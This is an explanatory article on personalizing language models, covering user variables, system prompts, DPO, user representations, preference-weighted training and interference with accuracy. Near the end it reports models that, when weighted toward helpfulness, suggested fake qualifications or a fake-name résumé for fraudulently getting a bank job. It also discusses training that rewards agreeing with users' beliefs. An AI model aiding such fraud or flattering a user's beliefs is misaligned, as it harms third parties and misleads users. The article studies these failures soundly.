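# Personalizing language models by conditioning on user variables, and turning those variables into prompts

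## User variables, prompts and conditional generation

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Personalizing one means making its output depend on who is asking as well as on what they ask. For example, a personalized chatbot might explain insulin in clinical terms to a nurse and in everyday words to a schoolchild. The usual method is to add a description of the user to the model's input, since every language model already accepts text.

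### From p(y | x) to p(y | x, u)

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a request x, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one token, appends it and repeats the step until it draws a stop signal. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

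Because the model samples its responses at random, the same request can get different responses on two runs. The model is therefore more accurately described as a distribution over responses than as a lookup table. We write this distribution as p(y | x), where x is the request, y is the response, and the vertical bar means "given". Personalization replaces it with p(y | x, u), where u describes the user. If u is text, adding it makes the input longer but doesn't change the model.

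Notation for personalized models varies between papers. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines an unpersonalized model as a function from queries to responses, and a personalized one as a function from query-profile pairs to responses. In *PrefReward* (2026), the second input is the user's history, a list of past prompts and the texts the user wrote for them, such as product reviews. *A Survey of Personalization* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2025) covers systems that search a document collection before they answer. User information can enter these systems when they rewrite the query, pick documents or write the response. User variables work as prompts only where the generator, the model that writes the response, reads them. If they affect only the query or the choice of documents, a nurse and a teacher could still get different answers, even though the generator reads nothing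 about either of them.

The formula doesn't specify how much the response should depend on u, and for many requests it should hardly depend on u at all. For example, five milligrams is 5,000 micrograms for every user. *PrefDisco* (2025) therefore treats identifying which attributes matter for a given user and task as the first step of personalization.

### An example record and its types of variable

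The following invented record will serve as the running example.

| Variable | Value | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Profession | nurse | fixed attribute |
| Reading level | 4 of 5 (5 is the hardest text) | ordered rating |
| Brevity | 0.7 | preference weight |
| Detail | 0.3 | preference weight |
| Humour | unset | missing value |

A fixed attribute, such as occupation, takes one value from a list and doesn't change between requests. The values have no order or degree, so there is no halfway point between nurse and teacher.

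Ordered ratings have a direction. Level 4 is harder than level 3, but the step from 3 to 4 isn't necessarily as big as the step from 1 to 2. OpenAI added ratings of this kind to ChatGPT in December 2025, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. The user picks More, Default or Less for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji.

A preference weight sets how much one quality counts when it competes with another. A brevity weight of 0.7 affects how responses rank against each other, but it does not set a length, such as 70% shorter than usual. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.4 for detail, while response B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With the record's weights of 0.7 for brevity and 0.3 for detail, A gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 and B gets 0.59, so A is the better response for this user. If the weights were swapped, B would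 score higher, 0.71 to 0.55.

Free text is whatever the user or someone else has written about the user. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) suggests using the product's custom instructions to state one's role, preferred tone and output formats, and guardrails such as asking when a request is unclear. Free text can express things that a fixed menu leaves out, but it has no defined set of values, so it is harder to check whether a response complied.

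A missing value is ambiguous. "Humour: unset" could mean that the user has no preference, that nobody asked, or that the application lost the answer. A system can fall back on its default, guess from the rest of the record, or wrongly treat the blank as a request for no jokes. *APM* (2026), a benchmark for style personalization, codes each trait of a user's writing as +1 if it is present, −1 if its opposite is present, or 0 if it is inactive. This distinguishes writing that is the opposite of enthusiastic from writing in which enthusiasm plays no part. ChatGPT's menus don't distinguish a user who chose Default on purpose from one who never opened the menu, though a researcher might want to separate them.

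### Attributes, preferences and beliefs

A profile might contain the lines "is a nurse", "prefers short answers" and "thinks vaccines are unsafe". In a prompt, all three are plain statements about a person, and nothing in their form marks them as different kinds of information, but each justifies a different change in the output.

Being a nurse is an attribute. It affects what the response can assume the user knows, so "subcutaneous" doesn't need a definition. Wanting short answers is a preference, and it directly affects the form of the response. The view about vaccines is a belief. It can reasonably affect which points a response covers, but it should not affect what the response says the evidence shows. For example, someone worried about safety who asks about the measles vaccine may be best served by more on the safety evidence.

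A model has to infer a user's preferences from their attributes, and that inference can fail. Jiang and colleagues define a profile as stable information that holds for every query, and a preference as specific to the query at hand. Their benchmark has 3,504 synthetic personas. In one task, the model must read a persona's past chats, infer a personality trait, work out which way of coping with distress suits people with that trait, and then give advice. The chats are about work and hobbies, so searching them for text that resembles the distressing event doesn't help. They found that standard personalization methods mostly picked up surface correlations and did not learn how the trait should determine the advice.

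*APM* goes further and makes the link between how users write and what they like arbitrary. One vector describes how a user writes, and a separate matrix maps it to the responses the user likes, so an enthusiastic writer may want dry replies. A model can learn that mapping only from feedback. The example record therefore needs a separate brevity weight, because nothing about nursing implies a preference for short replies.

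Papers differ in how they define these categories. *EXACT* (2026) uses "attributes" for a list that includes Formal, Concise, Empathetic, Analytic and Utilitarian. Most items on that list are preferences in the sense used here.

OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave include a version of the distinction between preferences and beliefs. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style may shift on implicit cues, while truthfulness and objectivity may change only on an explicit instruction and "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A belief in a user's profile is a cue rather than an instruction to agree. The rules themselves, published in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also bar personalization in ChatGPT from overriding anything stronger than a guideline. Guidelines are the weakest class of rule and cover most matters of style.

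### System prompts and user prompts

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it responds. Chat models take it as a list of messages, each labelled with a role. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. More loosely, "system prompt" means anything the operator places before the conversation, and "user prompt" means what the person types.

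When instructions conflict, one in a higher role overrides one in a lower role, and within a role the later instruction overrides the earlier one. The effect of a user variable therefore depends on its position as well as its wording. Suppose the nurse asks for a full account of the types of insulin. If "keep answers short" is in an earlier user message, the new request overrides it. If the same sentence is in a developer message, then on a literal reading it overrides the nurse's request, which is presumably not what anyone wanted. A developer can avoid this problem by writing "this user usually prefers short answers", which describes a preference instead of giving an instruction. Choosing between such wordings is part of rendering, the step that turns variables into text.

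OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new part on context tells the model to separate what a user said from what the model inferred, and never to let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level of authority. It also warns against using context "merely because it is available". These rules describe intended behavior, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully follow the document.

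### Fine-tuning, preference pairs and DPO

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute probabilities. It does this by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are good responses for the model to imitate.

Good examples are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better. The result is a preference pair: a request x, a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻. From many such pairs developers can train a reward model, a network that reads a request and a response and returns a single score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices:

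Pr(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged. The standard method then uses reinforcement learning to train the generator to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model.

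Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Under that penalized objective the best possible generator has a known form: the starting model's probabilities p₀(y | x), multiplied by e raised to r(x, y)/β and rescaled to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends on the request alone. That term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry gap. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on the pairs:

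−log σ( β log[ p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

Each DPO update makes y⁺ more likely and y⁻ less likely, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

None of these formulas includes the user variable u. Suppose 100 people compare a short and a long response to the same question, and 70 prefer the short one. A Bradley–Terry fit scores the short response higher by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and training pushes the model towards brevity for everyone, including the 30 who preferred the long response. With a 50–50 split, the two scores are equal and the model learns nothing about length from this question, even if all 100 people had firm views.

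Adding the user to the score, r(x, y, u), lets the gap be positive for the nurse and negative for someone else. In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one shared generator that reads a short text about the user alongside the request, because they consider fine-tuning a separate model for each person computationally infeasible. Their loss is the DPO loss with p also conditioned on that text. Producing such a text from raw data is the first step of a two-step formal model. Other methods use a frozen generator, whose parameters don't change. *EXACT*, for example, selects a few attributes for each user from that user's preferences and adds descriptions of them to the generator's prompt.

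Comparisons are also used to evaluate finished systems. Often a judge model, which is a language model, reads the request and two responses and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks a method's response over a baseline's, so with ties set aside, 50% means no advantage. Interpreting it requires knowing the baseline and what information the judge was given. Without the record, the judge's choice cannot show whether a response suits this nurse or merely reads well. Even with the record, the choice shows only which response the judge rated better, and both may have missed reading level 4.

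### Reliability, reproducibility and interference

Reliability is how closely the output matches the variables. For the example record, a reliable output is text at level 4 that favours brevity over detail. Reproducibility is how consistently the same variables produce the same behaviour when someone rewords the prompt, reruns it or changes the model. Interference occurs when user information changes something that should not depend on the user, such as whether a dose conversion is correct.

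Reliability, reproducibility and interference each need a different comparison. Testing reliability means comparing the response with the record. Testing reproducibility means comparing several responses made from the same record, which doesn't show whether any of them is right. A model that writes at level 2 every time it receives this record is reproducible but unreliable. Testing interference means comparing responses to the same request with and without the record. A model could write at level 4 on every run and still get a conversion wrong that it gets right when the word "nurse" is absent.

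Side effects are related to interference but milder. They are changes in attributes of the text that nobody asked to change. OpenAI is evidently aware of them, since its help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* specifies that the "Less" setting for warmth should keep the same length and completeness in a more neutral tone. The page illustrates both settings with job interview tips. The two samples are 26 words each, but only the neutral one recommends researching the company.

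## A formal model: infer a representation of the user, then generate from it

The formula p(y | x, u) takes the description of the user as given. An application usually starts with something messier. For the nurse, it might hold a half-completed settings form, forty old conversations and a few choices between pairs of responses. In their paper on POPI, Chen and colleagues break the problem into two functions:

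z = f(s)

y = g(x, z)

Here s is the user signals, meaning everything the application knows about the user before any processing. The inference function f turns s into a user representation z, and the generator g produces the response y from the request x and z. Both functions are usually language models, so z is more precisely a sample from p(z | s), and y is a sample from p(y | x, z). In this model, f does not take the request as input, and the signals can affect the response only through z. If f drops the fact that the user is a nurse, g cannot recover it.

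### Raw history, written profiles and learned vectors

The simplest f copies its input, so z = s. An application does this when it pastes a user's old conversations into the prompt, which leaves all the inference to g.

If f writes a profile, z is a short text such as "a nurse who prefers brief answers". When the signals are already tidy variables, as in the example record, f can be a template that turns them into sentences, but when they are raw, f has to infer the profile from them. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement to predict how people rate things. One model reads some of a person's past ratings and describes the values that would explain them, and a second model predicts the person's other ratings from that description.

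When z is a learned vector, it is a list of numbers that enters the generator alongside the numerical form of the words in the prompt. In *Styles + Persona-plug = Customized LLMs* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), f condenses the user's history into a text profile, encodes the profile as numbers, and passes these through a small trained network.

A language model can generate responses without z as an input, and z can then be used to choose among them. *PrefReward* represents a user as a table that scores texts the user wrote on 41 style labels, such as "formal" and "vivid". Its g generates ten candidate responses and keeps the one whose mix of labels is closest to the user's average.

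Chen and colleagues want to keep f and g separate so that developers can improve one without changing the other. They prefer text for z because any language model can read it, whereas a vector is tied to the generator it was trained with. They also propose testing f by pairing the same z with a different generator. If z stops working, f has encoded quirks of the original generator along with the user's preferences.

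The split also matters for evaluation, because a good response doesn't show which function made it good. As *APM* points out, a model whose responses are always long, polite and cautious can score well on personalization benchmarks without inferring anything about the user.

### Stable preferences and changing requests

The system computes z before the request arrives, so Chen and colleagues assume that preferences are stable and do not depend on the request. This assumption is more restrictive when z is small. A single brevity weight of 0.7, for example, cannot express a rule such as "brief answers about shifts, full ones about drugs". A long enough z could contain that rule, and g could apply it because g also takes x as input. Setting z = s removes the assumption.

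*EXACT* documents users whose preferred style changes with the topic. One user, comparing summaries of Reddit posts, chose a neutral restatement of the facts for a post about wedding invitations. For a post about an insurance claim, the same user chose a summary full of context over a bare one. Another user wanted numbered steps for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for last-minute exam tips.

Each of these examples rests on single choices, and people are not very consistent, so some apparent changes of taste are probably noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest in which ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, compared with about 50% by chance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in which annotators scored identical content differently on different occasions.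 It classifies 57% of them as non-attitudes, where the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference, and another 32% as constructed preferences, where legitimate ways of judging the content conflict.

A better test is whether the topic helps to predict new choices. For each past choice, the *EXACT* system picks the three of 42 attributes that most favour the response the user preferred. For a new request, it finds the most similar past request and adds that request's attributes to the prompt. An ablation compared this method with giving each user one fixed set of attributes. Each method's score is the share of held-out pairs in which the attributes moved the generator towards the preferred response.

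| Generator | Attributes matched to the request | One fixed set per user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.12% | 57.43% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.01% | 57.21% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.75% | 54.23% |

The gains of 6.5 to 9 points suggest that preferences depend on the request, because pure noise would be unrelated to the topic. They don't show that this dependence differs between users, since nearly everyone might want numbered steps for a lasagne recipe. Using a different user's attributes from a similar request would test this, but the ablation has no such control.

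Part of a user's preference also seems to stay the same. *EXACT* examines three users, and the matching step chose two sets of attributes for each. For two of the three, "Concise" is in both sets while the other attributes change, for example from "Formal" to "Internet Slang". This fits a distinction in the survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) between behavioural preferences, about how a user communicates and reasons, and topical ones, which vary more with context.

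Averaging over topics has a cost that more data cannot remove. Let μⱼ be the best setting for topic j, and μ̄ the average over all topics. If the system estimates one setting from m past observations, its expected squared error on topic j is

(μ̄ − μⱼ)² + (noise variance) / m

Suppose the nurse's ideal length is +1 for drug questions and −1 for shift questions, and the two are equally common. The average is 0, which is wrong by 1 for every question, however large m gets. Separate estimates for each topic remove this bias but are noisier, because each uses fewer observations. The theorem in *EXACT* covers only the positions of requests in a numerical space of meanings, and it applies to preferences only if they vary with the topic.

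The obvious fix is to give f the request as an input too, so that z = f(s, x). Chen and colleagues tried this on ELIX, a dataset of scientific explanations. With a frozen generator, the win rate over an unpersonalized model rose from 63.84% to 66.36%, a gain within the margin of error. They take the small gain as support for their assumption. But ELIX gives every user one fixed education level, from child to expert, so the preferences it was built around barely depend on the request. The result is therefore weak evidence about users like those in *EXACT*.

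The repair also has drawbacks. The system must recompute z for every request, and f must infer which preference is relevant. In *CUPID* (2025), a benchmark of context-dependent preferences, all ten models did this with precision below 50% and recall below 65%. The relevant context may also be missing from x. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user who wants different responses when casually exploring a topic and when making a critical decision. The user could type the same question in both situations.

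### Splitting the training loss

With the summary written as z, the DPO loss that Chen and colleagues use is:

−log σ( β log[ p(y⁺ | x, z) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ p(y⁻ | x, z) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

The starting model p₀ doesn't take z as input. Let L be the average of this loss over users, pairs and draws of z. L can be split into parts that show what training rewards. Let q be the request and the two responses in no particular order, and let c be the response the user chose.

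1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the σ(…) in the loss is the probability that the generator implicitly gives to the user's actual choice. Call it Q(c | q, z). Then L is the average of −log Q(c | q, z).
2. Let P(c | q, z) be the true probability of that choice among users with this z. Adding and subtracting log P gives −log Q = log(P/Q) − log P.
3. The average of log(P/Q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far Q is from P and is zero only when they match. The average of −log P is the entropy H(c | q, z), the uncertainty about the choice that remains once z is known.
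4. Without z, the uncertainty is H(c | q). The mutual information I(c; z | q) is defined as the reduction that z brings, so H(c | q, z) = H(c | q) − I(c; z | q).

Putting these together:

L = KL(P ‖ Q) + H(c | q) − I(c; z | q)

The loss is the generator's error, plus a constant, minus the information z carries about which response the user prefers. The constant reflects how unpredictable choices are when the user is unknown, and training cannot change it. Chen and colleagues write x where this derivation has q, leaving the two responses implicit.

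Take two equally common kinds of user, one of whom always prefers response A and the other response B. Without z, the choice is a coin flip, so H(c | q) is 1 bit. A z that always identifies the right kind of user removes the whole bit. If z is right 80% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

so z has removed only about 0.28 bits. How much the loss falls depends on what the generator does with z:

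| z | Generator's confidence in z | Generator error | Constant | Information in z | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always right | 100% (the limiting case) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| right 80% of the time | 80% | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| right 80% of the time | 50% (ignores z) | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 | 1 |
| right 80% of the time | 99% | 0.62 | 1 | 0.28 | 1.34 |

In the last row, the generator relies too heavily on a fairly good summary, so its loss is higher than if it had used no information about the user.

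People's inconsistency limits how much a description of them can reduce uncertainty about their choices. Suppose someone picks their usual favourite with probability 0.8 each time, independently. Their choices in two sittings would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which matches the retest figure in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If real users were like that, even a perfect description of them would remove only 0.28 bits of uncertainty in the example. This is a rough calculation from ten people, and it assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. In fact, agreement was 73.9% where people had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

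The loss doesn't reward a summary for repeating what the request already shows. If the nurse's question is full of clinical terms, "likes clinical terms" adds little. The loss also doesn't reward including preferences on which the training pairs never differ. The loss terms are not separate problems for f and g, because changing z also changes the generator's error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the loss prevents f from tailoring its summaries to one particular generator.

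Sorensen and colleagues measured a practical version of the information term. They trained one model to predict ratings with some representation of the rater and another without it, then compared their losses on people who were in neither model's training data. The difference measures only the information that the model uses. Across four large datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments, a person's past ratings gave the most information. Written profiles kept over 70% of that information. Demographic attributes generally added little, except in the survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation was highly predictive. The data were multiple-choice ratings rather than choices between long responses, but the results suggest that "nurse" may be one of the less informative rows in the example record, at least as a guide to taste.

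### Personalization as a difference from neutral output

Song and colleagues start from what a user writes rather than from what the user chooses. They define personalization as the difference between a user's own text and what an unpersonalized model would produce for the same request. Their score for a text y is

r(y) = log p(y | x, u) − log p₀(y | x)

A positive score means personalization made the text more likely. If the neutral model gives a phrase a probability of 0.2% and the personalized model gives it 1%, the score is ln(1%/0.2%) = ln 5, or about 1.6. For training, the user's text is the preferred response and the neutral model's output is the dispreferred one. When the request includes a style instruction, such as "be concise and formal", the neutral output follows it too, so the difference between the two responses excludes the style that any user would have received.

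Multiplied by β, this is the score inside the DPO loss, so the mathematics is nearly the same as before, but the residual view rewards text that resembles the user's writing. That is right for drafting a headline in a journalist's style. It is riskier for answering questions, since a nurse who types in clipped fragments may want full sentences back. Every training pair also contrasts human text with model text, so the system may partly learn how people in general differ from the model.

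Song and colleagues' system relaxes the assumption about requests by adding a second vector, computed from x, alongside the user vector. It also multiplies the user vector by a strength α that the operator sets. At α = 0, every user gets the same distribution of responses to a given request, though someone still has to decide when that is appropriate.

### When z should have no effect

Like p(y | x, u), the formula y = g(x, z) doesn't identify the requests for which the user should make no difference. For these, the strictest condition is that the whole distribution of responses stays the same:

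p(y | x, z) = p(y | x, z′) for every response y and all representations z and z′, including an empty one

This is too strict for most purposes. The nurse and the schoolchild should get the same answer to a dose conversion, but one can get it in a terse line and the other in a friendly sentence. A more useful condition applies only to the part of the response that should not vary. Let h(y) extract that part, here the converted dose. Then there is no interference if

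Pr( h(y) = a | x, z ) = Pr( h(y) = a | x, z′ ) for every possible answer a

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) state a condition of this kind for prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They require approximate equality, and only where the attribute is irrelevant to the task. Their h covers conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Personalization needs a narrower h, because users often ask for a different tone. Demir, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that h has no general form for open-ended text, and they train on reward-model scores instead.

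The condition compares distributions, so one response with the profile and one without cannot show whether it holds. A model can also satisfy the condition and still be wrong, for example by giving every user the same incorrect conversion.

The loss from the previous section can teach the generator to ignore z, but only if users in the data make the same choices regardless of z. In that case, a generator whose preferences shift with z has a larger error term. But if users who distrust vaccines prefer responses that agree with them, the same loss rewards the generator for agreeing. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark of whether models withhold stored preferences that don't suit the recipient or task, concludes that current training seems to emphasize following preferences and gives little guidance on when to withhold them.

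*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) labels each preference, for each request, with the correct decision, either Apply or Suppress. A liking for jokes might get Apply in a chat and Suppress in a letter to a bereaved family. Models are good at assigning these labels when that is their only task. On the *BenchPreS* data, Gemma 4 31B correctly labelled 99% of the preferences it should suppress, but a judge model scored the presence of those same preferences in its written responses at 9.44 out of 10. Telling a model that it would have to write a response afterwards was enough to push its labels towards Apply, although it could still tell the two kinds of preference apart about as well as before. Subtracting a constant from the model's score for Apply reduced the problem, with little effect on the preferences that belonged in the response.

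## Models trained to follow preference weights and control codes

The example record gives brevity a weight of 0.7 and detail a weight of 0.3. An ordinary language model's training data probably contains few texts that pair such weights with suitable responses. Developers train a preference-conditioned model on such pairs, with the variable in the input and a matching output, so that the model learns how each value should change the response.

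### Control codes and named fields

*CTRL* (2019) is an early model of this kind, trained with a control code c in front of every text. The codes came from information already in the data, such as the web address or Reddit forum where a text had appeared. The model learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given its code, and a user could then choose the code. The code takes effect from the first word, when there is no earlier text to set the style.

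CTRL introduced special tokens for its codes, while *PEER* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2022), a set of models for editing documents, uses key=value fields in ordinary text. The model that explains edits has a length field with four values, from "s" for fewer than two words to "xl" for six or more. A program can compute such values from the training text, so nobody has to label it by hand. The main editing model has no fields, because Schick and colleagues did not want to assume which edits people would ask for.

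SteerLM, a 2023 method, uses a second model to rate qualities that are harder to measure than length, such as helpfulness. In the version that *HelpSteer* (2023) describes, this attribute prediction model learns to rate responses on nine attributes from 0 to 4. Its ratings go into the generator's training prompts, so a user can later request a 4 for one attribute and a 1 for another.

This training never checks whether the generator's own responses have the requested ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) adds a check. A reward model estimates P(a | x, y), the probability that response y to request x has attributes a. By Bayes' rule, the ideal generator satisfies

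P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

The generator samples several responses to each request, and further training moves it towards this distribution.

### Rewards-in-Context

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is designed to handle trade-offs between attributes, which SteerLM does not account for. It needs one reward model per objective, so for the example record someone would first have to build one for brevity and one for detail.

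In the first stage, the reward models score every response in an existing dataset. The developers rescale each objective's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, round them to one decimal place, and write them into the prompt after a marker for each objective. The prompt for a short, thin answer about insulin might then include a brevity score of 1.4 and a detail score of −0.9. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes

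−log p(y | x, r₁, …, r_N)

where r₁ to r_N are the scores of the response y itself. Bad responses stay in the data, because their prompts label them as bad and they show the model what low scores look like.

The second stage adds examples near the Pareto front. An outcome is on this front if no other outcome is better on one objective and at least as good on the rest. In the example from the first section, response A scored 0.9 for brevity and 0.4 for detail, and response B scored 0.5 and 0.8. A is briefer and B is more detailed, so both are on the front. A response with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 is not, because A is briefer and equally detailed.

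Ordinary datasets contain few responses near the Pareto front. Yang and colleagues therefore had the model answer 20,000 training prompts with targets set to the maximum score on every objective but one, and a random score on that one. The reward models scored the answers, and a filter kept those at or above the 70th percentile on at least one objective, even if they scored poorly on another. The model then trained on these answers and on original data that had passed the same filter.

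In the third stage, a user supplies weights. A formula must convert these weights into scores, because the model was trained to take scores as input.

### Weights and target scores

Unlike a weight, a target score sets how brief the answer should be. The weight doesn't determine the target, and Yang and colleagues tested three ways to convert weights into targets. For the example record, they give these targets, as percentages of the range between the lowest and highest scores in the training data.

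| Conversion | Brevity (weight 0.7) | Detail (weight 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 70% | 30% |
| p = 2 | 92% | 39% |
| p = ∞ | 100% | 60% |

The linear conversion uses each weight as a percentage. The other two conversions maximize the weighted sum of the scores, subject to a limit on the scores' combined size, and the parameter p sets the shape of that limit. With p = 2, each target is the weight divided by the square root of the sum of squared weights, so brevity, with a weight of 0.7, gets 0.7/√0.58, or 92%. The main experiments used p = ∞, which gives a target of 100% to any objective with a weight of at least 1/N, where N is the number of objectives. An objective with a smaller weight w gets N·w, so detail, with a weight of 0.3, gets 2 × 0.3 = 60%.

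Under p = ∞, every brevity weight from 0.5 to 1 therefore produces the same brevity target. If the nurse raises the weight from 0.7 to 0.9, the detail target falls from 60% to 20%, but the brevity target doesn't change.

The linear conversion gave the worst trade-offs. The other two performed almost identically, although they lead to requests for different amounts of detail. A trade-off curve shows only which combinations of scores a method can reach, so two conversions can trace the same curve and still put the weights 0.7/0.3 at different points on it.

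Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for two tasks. For a chat assistant, they traded helpfulness against harmlessness, and helpfulness against humour. For summaries of Reddit posts, they traded faithfulness to the post against each of two measures of human preference. They compared the method with two that need more computation. Multi-objective RLHF uses reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each combination of weights. Rewarded Soups trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in proportion to the weights.

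Each method's average scores on 2,000 test prompts, plotted for a range of weights, form its trade-off curve. The curve for Rewards-in-Context lay outside both of the others, meaning better compromises. Its training was also much cheaper in the assistant experiment:

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF, five weight settings | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded Soups | 622.7 |
| Rewards-in-Context, two rounds of extra data | 153.2 |
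| Rewards-in-Context, no extra data | 54.0 |

On the summaries, part of the advantage may come from the starting point. Llama 2 was already good at writing faithful summaries, and fine-tuning it on preferred ones made it worse at this. Both baselines began from the fine-tuned model and had difficulty recovering the loss. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the reward models that labelled the training data also scored the test responses. The curves show that the method raises those scores, but they don't show whether readers would notice the difference.

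### Multi-Objective Online DPO

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, dropped the conversion and trained a model to read the weights themselves. "Online" means that the model learns from responses it has just written. Each training step works as follows:

1. A program draws random weights that sum to one and rounds them to one decimal place.
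2. It writes them in front of the request, each next to the name of its objective, for example "Brevity: 0.7, Detail: 0.3".
3. The model writes two responses.
4. The reward models score both responses without seeing the weights, and the program computes each response's weighted sum.
5. The response with the higher sum becomes y⁺, the other becomes y⁻, and the model gets an ordinary DPO update.

Suppose the two responses are A and B again. A is preferred under the record's weights, so the update makes A more likely after that prefix. If the weights are swapped, B is preferred, and the update makes B more likely instead. Training on both cases teaches the model how the weights in the prefix should affect its response.

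The experiments used two small versions of Google's PaLM 2 and two pairs of objectives: helpfulness against harmlessness in chat, and overall quality against factual consistency in summaries. The baselines included Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context, and a model that took the same weights as input but was trained with reinforcement learning. Gupta and colleagues gave all methods similar amounts of compute and tested each at 11 weight settings.

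The new method's curve dominated those of all the baselines except a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains its specialists with online DPO. That variant reached the highest score on each single objective but did worse at compromises between them, because each specialist did badly on the objective it had not been trained for. Rewards-in-Context spread its outputs well along the curve early on and then stopped improving. The new method's outputs started with a narrow spread that widened with training.

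To reduce the circularity, Gupta and colleagues also had a separate language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare 1,000 responses. In these comparisons, their method's win rate was 3–15% higher than every baseline's.

The results depend on how the program draws the weights. On the chat data, when the program mostly drew extreme weights such as 0.9 and 0.1, the model collapsed into two modes, helpful or harmless, and could not balance them. On the summaries, when it drew mostly balanced weights, the outputs bunched around a single compromise. Developers therefore have to tune the sampling for each set of objectives.

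One example suggests that the effect of a preference weight depends heavily on the model that learned it. Gupta and colleagues gave three models a helpfulness weight of 0.8 and a harmlessness weight of 0.2, and asked each how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. The online DPO model advised against it and listed the risks. The reinforcement learning model suggested making up qualifications. The Rewards-in-Context model suggested a résumé with a fake name and address, and warned about getting caught.

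### Training that uses weights as targets

Newer work on controllability blurs the line between weights and targets. In He, Yang and colleagues' *One Model for All* (2026), the weights again go in front of the request, and reinforcement learning optimizes two terms. One is the usual weighted sum of objectives. The other is a penalty for average scores that differ from the weights themselves:

penalty = max( 0, mean squared gap between scores and weights − φ )

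where φ is a tolerance. For the example record, the model should average 0.7 for brevity and 0.3 for detail. Suppose it averages 0.9 and 0.4, like response A. That is better on both objectives, but the mean squared gap is (0.2² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.025. If φ is smaller than that, the penalty pushes both scores down while the weighted sum pushes them up. He and colleagues accept this because they want control, and they stress that a higher reward isn't always a better outcome for the user.

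They measured control with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the outputs fall in exactly the order of the weights. Their model scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives. Rewards-in-Context scored 0.78 on humour against helpfulness and 0.91 on harmlessness against helpfulness. Rewarded Soups, an older method, was already close to the maximum, with 1.00 and 0.96. Tau also ignores the size of each change, so it can't detect miscalibration. A model whose brevity score rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 as the weight went from 0 to 1 could still get a perfect tau.

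### Weights applied during decoding

A developer can also leave the generator frozen and apply the weights as it chooses each token. The general form is

p(token) ∝ p₀(token) · exp( (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / β )

where p₀ is the frozen model's probability, r₁ and r₂ say how well the token serves each objective, and a smaller β makes the weights more forceful. An earlier method, GenARM, trained a separate token-level reward model for each objective. *PARM* (2025) replaces them with a single reward model that takes the weights as input. This makes generation cheaper, and the output follows the weights more closely than with reward models that trained in ignorance of one another. A small *PARM* model can also guide a larger generator.

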